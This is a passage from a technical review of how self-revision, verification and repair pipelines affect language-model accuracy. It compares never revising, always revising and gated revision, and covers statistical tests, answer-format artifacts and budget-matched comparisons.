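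Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds of CPU time. The system usually caught errors quickly, so it deleted only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, depending on the model.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted at least once | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
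| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 7% |

When an answer is interrupted, the model keeps the text before the error, so the repair is short. With an interruption rate of 53%, rewriting the whole answer each time would add many more tokens. If all the extra tokens came from interrupted answers, each of those answers used about 380 to 570 extra tokens, compared with about 1,750 to 3,320 for a complete answer.

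To see where the improvement came from, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same detection rule on finished answers from the unchecked runs. Accuracy on flagged answers was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher with live correction than without it, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed. Qwen3-30B gained most on problems that it solved on some attempts but not others, which suggests that the checks mainly prevent slips on problems the model can already solve.

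The checker tests only whether each equation is true, so if the model misreads the problem and then calculates correctly, every check passes. Symbolic mathematics also suits this method unusually well because its solutions contain many explicit equations. A prose answer might contain almost nothing to check.

### Would more samples be a better use of the computation?

The computation used for checks and repairs could instead generate more samples, with a majority vote to choose the answer. This alternative hardly applies to the claim checker, which uses only 7% more tokens, too few for even one more sample. Most other repair methods use enough computation that they need to be compared with majority voting.

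Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare ESV with a vote over eight samples, and few studies make such a comparison. They doubt that the larger vote would have matched ESV, because the fourth sample added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on their three benchmarks.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reported large gains from revision, but with many more model calls than the baseline. They sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and took a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five problem sets was 44.6%, compared with 39.0% for a majority vote over eight unrevised samples. Revision took 104 model calls per problem, compared with 8 for the plain vote.

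Bilal and colleagues say that this isn't an equal-budget comparison. It shows that refinement can improve a fixed set of samples, but not whether 96 more samples would have done better. Using a separate model to score the eight original samples and pick the best gave 42.2%, more than half the gain for less than a quarter of the extra computation.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, provides the missing test by giving each method the same limit on arithmetic operations per question. Prompts, discarded text and unfinished answers all count towards the limit. The paper's method, ARR, starts with four solutions and revises each one until a revision reproduces its input exactly. Because the model always picks its most probable next token, further revisions would only repeat the same text. ARR therefore keeps that solution's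 answer as a vote and uses the remaining computation for a new sample.

On MATH-500, ARR and majority voting both reached 84.6% accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the largest budget. ARR collected 15 votes per question, compared with 93 for majority voting, and needed 41% as many sequential steps. In a timing test on a subset of the problems at half that budget, the two methods were again equally accurate, with a median wait of 78.5 seconds for ARR and 176.5 seconds for voting.

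ARR was faster when the methods were compared at equal computation. When they were instead limited to 8,000 sequential steps, they were again equally accurate on MATH-500, but voting used less than half as much computation as ARR. A team might therefore prefer ARR if it is short of time, or voting if it is short of computing power.

ARR also did worse than voting on some tasks, by up to 7.3 points on two sets of competition problems and up to 20.4 points on a set of logic and spatial puzzles. The difference depended largely on how many more answers revision fixed than it broke. ARR beat voting by an average of 1.3 points when this net figure was above 0.25% of revisions, and lost by 8.7 when it was negative.

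Even where ARR did well, new samples contributed more than revision. A version that never replaced its four original solutions reached only 81.5% on MATH-500, although it used less than half the budget. Another method kept revising its solutions with some randomness, and made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

Bilal and colleagues also found a way to shorten the wait for revisions. Revisions repeat much of the draft, so prompt lookup decoding can copy matching text from the prompt and verify several tokens in one step. In the timing test, this cut ARR's median wait from 78.5 to 42.5 seconds without changing accuracy.

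İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, compared 26 ways of selecting, checking, repairing or otherwise improving programs, mostly with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline was a form of best-of-N sampling that drew eight programs and delivered the first to pass the visible tests. Hidden tests then determined whether that program was correct. Every repair call counted against the same budget, because leaving repairs uncounted would give a method extra attempts.

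None of the 26 methods, six of which were forms of repair, beat best-of-N. On hard tasks, the models often couldn't produce a correct program. İşcan drew 16 samples for each of 30 hard tasks, and 16 of those tasks still had no correct program. Extra sampling also helped little, since going from eight samples to 16 gave only three more tasks a correct program.

These results don't rule out a modest benefit from repair. İşcan tested the repair methods on small benchmarks and required a net gain of at least six tasks. On the main benchmark of 52 to 80 tasks, that is a gain of 7.5 to 11.5 percentage points. An improvement the size of ESV's would have failed that test. The models tested are also far smaller than those most companies would use for programming.

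The only accuracy gain in İşcan's study came from reading the models' output more carefully. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B sometimes wrote a correct program but surrounded it with prose, or named a function "Add" when the test called "add". Recovering these programs raised its score on HumanEval+, a set of 164 coding tasks, from 29 to 41 without another model call. It makes sense to look for such losses before adding repair calls.

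İşcan also tried stopping early, once at least four programs that passed the visible tests behaved alike and formed a larger group than any other. On 80 tasks, this used 19% fewer samples than always drawing all eight, with no measured loss of accuracy. But a system that already stops at the first program to pass the visible tests would save almost nothing more.

Extra samples are a weaker alternative when the check supplies a fact the model doesn't know, as the database did for unfamiliar molecular formulas in the chemistry study.

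## Testing the pipeline against never revising and always revising

A selective repair pipeline needs to beat both delivering every draft unrevised and revising every draft. If it beats the first but not the second, the gain may come from the repair step, and the gate may add nothing. If it does not beat the first, it would have been better to leave every draft alone.

### Running all three policies on the same drafts

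The fairest test uses the same kind of log as the threshold search, with every draft repaired once and both versions scored. All three policies are then applied to the same pairs of answers. If each policy generated its own drafts, part of the difference between them would come from luck in the drafts.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and 80% draft accuracy, revising every answer corrected 60 wrong ones and made 80 correct ones wrong. The gate let through 42 of the corrections and 12 of the new errors.

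| The gated pipeline compared with | Only the gated pipeline is right | Only the other policy is right | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revising | 42 (fixes let through) | 12 (breakages let through) | 30 |
| Always revising | 68 (breakages blocked) | 18 (fixes blocked) | 50 |

Zhang stresses that if we compare only with the drafts, we credit the gate with improvements that came from revision. The second row avoids this because it counts only the repairs that the gate blocked.

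A breakage rate also needs a stated denominator. The 12 breakages are 1.2% of all answers, 1.5% of the 800 correct drafts, and 10% of the 120 correct drafts that went through repair. Zhang divides by the correct drafts, while Stav and colleagues divide by all questions. The highest breakage rate Stav and colleagues report on the SAT task is 2.1% of all questions, for Mistral Large. Only 34.6% of that model's drafts were correct, so revision broke about 6.1% of the correct ones.

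The test also needs a rule for missing answers. Stav and colleagues exclude questions for which the model returned no response, which is reasonable for studying how models reason. But a deployed pipeline has to deliver something even when a repair call times out, so its test should keep those questions and score whatever the pipeline would deliver, usually the draft.

### Telling a real lead from luck

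Using the same drafts also makes the statistical test more sensitive. In the example, never revising scores 80% and the gated pipeline scores 83%. If those scores came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. But both policies answered the same questions and were both right or both wrong on 946 of them, so the comparison depends only on the other 54.

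McNemar's test uses only those 54 questions. If the policies were equally good, each question would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 12 would then occur about once in 19,000 tests, so luck is a poor explanation for the gate's lead. In general, if only one policy is right on n questions and the less successful policy wins b of them, the probability is

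p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, b)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. (If the split is exactly even, p is 1.)

With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the same pipeline might fix four answers and break one. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 5)/32, or 37.5%, so the test couldn't rule out luck. If two policies differ on 5% of questions, a standard approximation gives about 430 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead, and about 3,900 for a one-point lead.

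The test gives equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one, so a team that considers breaking answers worse has to apply its own weights separately. The test also covers only the repairs in the log. Xia's GuardedRepair fixed between 12 and 19 answers in four runs on the same drafts, so a repair step that samples at random needs to be tested over several runs.

A result with no breakages is easy to misread. GuardedRepair broke nothing in its main run on 1,319 GSM8K questions. If its true breakage rate were 0.23% of questions, a run of that length would still show no breakages about 5% of the time. For n questions without a breakage, this upper limit is

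p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. (The Wilson interval is a little more cautious and extends to 0.29%.) In a service that answers a million questions a month, a rate of 0.23% would mean 2,300 spoiled answers.

GuardedRepair's gate flagged only 465 correct drafts, and repair could have broken only those. It broke none of them, which is still compatible with a damage rate of up to 0.64% among flagged correct drafts.

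### When revision only makes an answer readable

All these counts depend on the scoring program being able to read the answers. When it can't find an answer in the draft, it counts a revision that merely states the missing answer as a fix. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues measure how much of revision's apparent benefit comes from such revisions.

They separate these format effects from real changes of answer by sorting the questions into four groups:

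- If the program can read both answers, any change in correctness is a content effect.
- If it can read only the revision and the revision is correct, the question counts as a format recovery.
- If it can read only the draft and the draft was correct, the question counts as a format loss.
- If it can read neither answer, both are wrong and accuracy doesn't change.

The total then splits exactly:

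change in accuracy = content effect + format recoveries − format losses

The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with losses as negative numbers. Rounding makes one row differ slightly from its total.

| Model and task | Total change | Content effect | Format recoveries | Format losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
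| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU, longer review prompt | −1.0 | 0 | +4.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Revision greatly increased Qwen3.5-9B's total accuracy on MMLU, shown in the first column, but nearly all of the gain came from drafts that the program couldn't read, not from better reasoning. For the 2-billion-parameter model, revision made the readable answers worse even though total accuracy rose by eight points. With the longer review prompt, the model had to work through every option again, so more revisions hit the length limit, and a gain of 10.5 points became a loss of one point. On TriviaQA, however, most of the gain came from real changes of answer.

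Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the split counts a revision that turns an unreadable draft into a correct answer as a format recovery, even if its reasoning is also better. They ran a second test that kept the text of every draft and revision and forced a readable answer from each. For multiple-choice questions, they appended a request for a single letter and blocked every output except the valid options. For numerical questions, they allowed only digits and a few symbols. If unreadable answers caused the apparent gain, that gain should shrink towards the content effect.

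Where 8% or more of the drafts were unreadable to the program, forcing an answer closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the content effect. (This is the median of the six combinations of model and task in the paper's table that meet the 8% condition, although the number of combinations is given as eight in the text and 14 in the abstract.) Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, and Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 10.5 to 4.8.

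Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining roughly five points. Revision may have improved the reasoning behind some unreadable drafts, or the forced answer may have given the model another chance to think. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct. Either way, more than half of the apparent gain disappeared without any better reasoning.

This suggests an alternative to repair that takes little compute. In a related test, Chen and colleagues continued each unreadable draft with "Therefore, my final answer is" and allowed the model 32 more tokens. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, with prompts that often caused cut-off answers, this produced a correct answer for 63.5% of the unreadable drafts, compared with 19.2% for up to two rounds of full revision. Full revision did better than the short continuation on five of the eight combinations with reliable results, although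 on three of those five the continuation still reached at least 80% of revision's accuracy. The continuation doesn't always replace a repair, but it uses so few tokens that a team should try it first.

Even an unusual formatting instruction can distort a result. Chen and colleagues repeated a published method called IoE prompting, in which the model keeps its answer if confident and otherwise updates it. The original study reported that GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 78.5%. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, although the effect on the answers' content was slightly positive. The method expects the final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, so the answer-extraction program missed some correct answers.

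A strict scoring program is less of a problem if it is equally strict with both versions. When Chen and colleagues rescored three sets of MATH answers with algebra software, 27% to 29% of the readable rows were re-marked from wrong to right, but the content effects hardly changed.

A lenient program can be more misleading because it hides unreadable answers. An early version of Chen and colleagues' program accepted any stand-alone letter in a cut-off solution as the chosen option. When they forced a final answer from those drafts, it matched the program's reading in only 28% to 43% of cases on two sets of science questions. The split would wrongly count such misreadings as content.

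### Small models with poor signals, larger ones with little to gain

After setting aside the format effects, Chen and colleagues concluded that small models had errors to fix but poor confidence signals, while larger models had better signals but revision rarely changed their answers.

The experiment compared Qwen models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters with models of 4 and 9 billion on three tasks. In five of the six pairings of a smaller model with a task, revision changed between 7% and 20% of the readable answers and caused a net loss of 2.3 to 5.3 points. A gate that was good at deciding when to revise could have prevented much of that loss. But the best confidence signal for each pairing had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.79, and none of the six could reliably produce a one-point gain.

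Revision changed at most 3.1% of the larger models' readable answers on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues then calculated the result of always choosing correctly between the draft and the revision for 19 combinations with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Even at the top of the error bars, this perfect choice beat the better of never revising and always revising by at most 3.6 points.

They also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Total accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points across five tests, but the content effect was zero in all five. The program couldn't read between 22% and 49% of the drafts, perhaps because larger models write more and reach the length limit more often. These tests show the need for careful measurement, but they are weak evidence about repair because the content effect leaves out so many of the questions.

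The contrast between small and larger models also may not generalize. It comes from four Qwen models, one of each size, and Chen and colleagues note that an exact test on four models can't produce a p value below one third. The review prompt was short and told the models to keep their answer unless they found an error. A less constrained repair step, or one with outside evidence, might change more of a strong model's answers.

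### Three gates from 82 settings

Zhang's study is the widest direct comparison of the three policies. It covers 29 open-weight models and three tasks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some models lack results for some tasks, leaving 82 combinations of model and task. Always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

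The gates use only information available before the revision, such as the model's confidence and whether the draft states its answer in the right form. Three of them had quite different results.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

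Selective repair is well suited to cases like Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The gate let through 276 revisions that fixed wrong drafts and 106 that broke correct ones. If those counts cover all 3,270 questions, always revising must have broken at least 554 correct drafts, so the gate prevented at least about 450 breakages. It also avoided 71% of the tokens that the revisions would have used.

For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the improvement over never revising came from revision itself rather than from the gate. Revising every draft fixed 381 answers and broke 44. The gate blocked 12 of those fixes and 20 of the breakages, a net gain of eight questions out of 1,319 over always revising. This difference could easily be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.22). The gate saved only 9% of the revision tokens.

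The gate for Qwen3-Coder missed a gain of 27.6 points, and comparing it only with never revising would have made it look harmless. But the size of that gain may be misleading. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first drafts for Corr2Cause, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. The revision prompt told models to correct any answer that the premise didn't justify, which may have pushed Qwen3-Coder towards "no". Its score after revision, 83.7%, is slightly below what a constant answer seems to achieve. A test on yes-or-no questions should therefore include a policy that always gives the more common answer.

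Across the study, the gate scored higher than both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 combinations on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. It led by at least one percentage point in only seven combinations on BoolQ, none on GSM8K and two on Corr2Cause. Four combinations have no gate result.

Some of the apparent gains on GSM8K may also come from unfinished drafts. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% in Zhang's study, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.8% in the IoE test by Chen and colleagues. Zhang's program takes the last whole number in an answer, and at least one model had a limit of 256 tokens. A draft cut off partway could therefore have yielded an intermediate number, which the program would have counted as an ordinary wrong answer. Simple gates based only on the draft's form did about as well as the full gates, or better, although the comparison covers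 different sets of models.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the records behind them are incomplete. Question-by-question records confirm the accuracies before and after revision for only two combinations, both on GSM8K. For many of the gates, Zhang couldn't match the reported result to a saved configuration or confirm that the training and test questions were separate. Some earlier versions of the program chose the threshold using the same questions they used for validation, which would make a gate look better than it is.

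Three records also describe gates that sent every draft to repair but list different accuracies for those gates than for always revising, which is impossible if both figures cover the same questions. The three examples above therefore illustrate what can happen, but the study can't establish how often a gate performs best.

### Overruling a majority vote

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines workflow planning, in which a model chooses software tools and decides how data should pass between them, on 183 disaster-response tasks. In one task, the plan has to generate a satellite image and run two separate analyses on it. Of 32 sampled plans, seven were correct, but the other 25 fed the output of one analysis into the other, so the wrong plan won the vote.

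Here, the draft is the plan the majority chose, and the repair is the plan a verifier chose. The verifier, GPT-4o, received the three most popular plans and their tools' specifications, but not the vote counts. An initial test used only cases where the majority was wrong and one of the three plans was right. The verifier chose correctly in 90 of 181 cases, compared with an expected 66 for random guessing.

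That result doesn't show how the verifier affects correct majorities. When the verifier judged every case with at least two competing plans, it fixed the same 90 errors (19% of the wrong majorities) but overturned 175 correct decisions (27% of the correct majorities). At those rates, always following the verifier would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 41% of the majorities were correct, but 58% of them were correct.

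The researchers then let the verifier overrule a vote only when the gap between the two leading plans was at most 15% of the votes. This removed most of the harm.

| Policy | Errors fixed | Correct choices broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the verifier | 90 | 175 | −85 |
| Follow the verifier in close votes | 31 | 27 | +4 |
| Same, with the limit chosen on other runs | 38 | 39 | −1 |

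The gate was much better than always following the verifier, but no real improvement over ignoring it. It gained only four cases out of 1,647 over ignoring the verifier (p = 0.69). Even that p value overstates the evidence for a gain, because the same 183 tasks appear in nine sets of results and the researchers picked the 15% limit after seeing all of them. When they chose the limit on some runs and tested it on others, the gain disappeared.

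The verifier broke 43% of the correct majorities in the closest votes and 25% in the most lopsided ones. It was no safer in close votes; there were just fewer correct majorities to break. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a stronger verifier might have done better.

The same study shows why the methods being compared need the same prompts. A method described as tree search found a correct plan for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for ordinary sampling. When ordinary sampling used the tree search's prompt, it found a correct plan for 154. A new repair pipeline often comes with a better prompt, so never revising and always revising should be tested with that prompt too.

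### Which tasks and models gain from revision

The effect of revision depends heavily on the type of task. Stav and colleagues broke BBEH down into 23 smaller tasks and averaged the change in accuracy on each over five models. Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about which person has which attribute, 12.7 on time arithmetic and 10.1 on counting objects. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations and 2.5 on sports questions.

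Two language models rated how easy each task's answers were to verify and how much reasoning the task required. Revision helped more on tasks rated higher on either measure, with correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. The pattern was less consistent for individual models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's gains were almost unrelated to ease of verification.

The models differ mainly in how often they change correct answers to wrong ones. The table converts Stav and colleagues' results on multiple-choice BBEH questions into the correction and damage rates used throughout.

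| Model | Draft accuracy | Correction rate | Damage rate | Change from always revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 11.8% | 35.1% | −1.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 8.3% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 26.7% | 23.2% | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | +1.1 |

Damage rates vary more than correction rates. The highest damage rate is more than ten times the lowest, compared with a little over twice for correction rates. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large fixed almost the same share of their errors, but DeepSeek gained overall and Mistral lost because Mistral made four times as large a share of its correct answers wrong. Gemini 3 Pro gained little because it had few errors left to fix.

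These figures also cast doubt on the idea that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggests that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips and more errors of interpretation, which are harder to fix. But its strongest model made only 30 errors, so the 95% interval around its low correction rate of 16.7% runs from 6% to 35%. The intervals for the two weaker models fall almost entirely within that range. The study also tested revision only on wrong drafts, so it gives no damage rate and can't show which models would gain overall.

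The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same BoolQ drafts, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while prompts that urged the model to switch its answer increased breakages more than fixes.

A tool that checks individual steps can change whether revision helps. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each solution into claims and checked them in order, using mathematical software where necessary. The model reworked the solution from the first claim that failed, and the system delivered the draft if every claim passed.

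Across four recent models and 170 competition problems, the pipeline raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. It fixed 152 wrong answers, a correction rate of about 39%, and broke 5 correct ones, a damage rate of under 2%. Self-Refine, starting from the same drafts, reached 50.3%. On the 30 problems that all four models had solved at the first attempt, revision could only lower accuracy, and it did so slightly.

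This is much better than most results for unaided revision, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because Zou and colleagues didn't test their repair step on every draft. Their method also used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine, on the one model for which they compare total use. They count answers without a readable result as wrong, so some of the 152 fixes may only have made an answer readable.

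### Choosing among the three policies

The results differ so much between models and tasks that a team should make the choice separately for each type of question, in this order:

1. Make the answers readable. Record how many drafts and revisions the scoring program can't read, raise length limits where necessary, and force a final answer before counting anything as a fix.
2. Set a minimum gain. One percentage point is a reasonable starting point, but it should be higher if repairs are slow or expensive.
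3. Compare the two simple policies on the same drafts. Choose always revising if it beats never revising by at least the minimum gain and a paired test makes luck unlikely. Otherwise, choose never revising.
4. Freeze the gate and its threshold, then compare it with that choice on new questions. Use the gate if it wins by the minimum gain and again passes the paired test.
5. If the gate only matches always revising, use it when it saves enough computation after counting the cost of the check. The test should be large enough to rule out a loss of accuracy that would matter. If the gate only matches never revising, deliver the drafts.

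If breaking a correct answer matters more than fixing a wrong one, each comparison should weight the counts accordingly. A new model, repair prompt or mix of questions requires a new test, because any of them can change which policy performs best.
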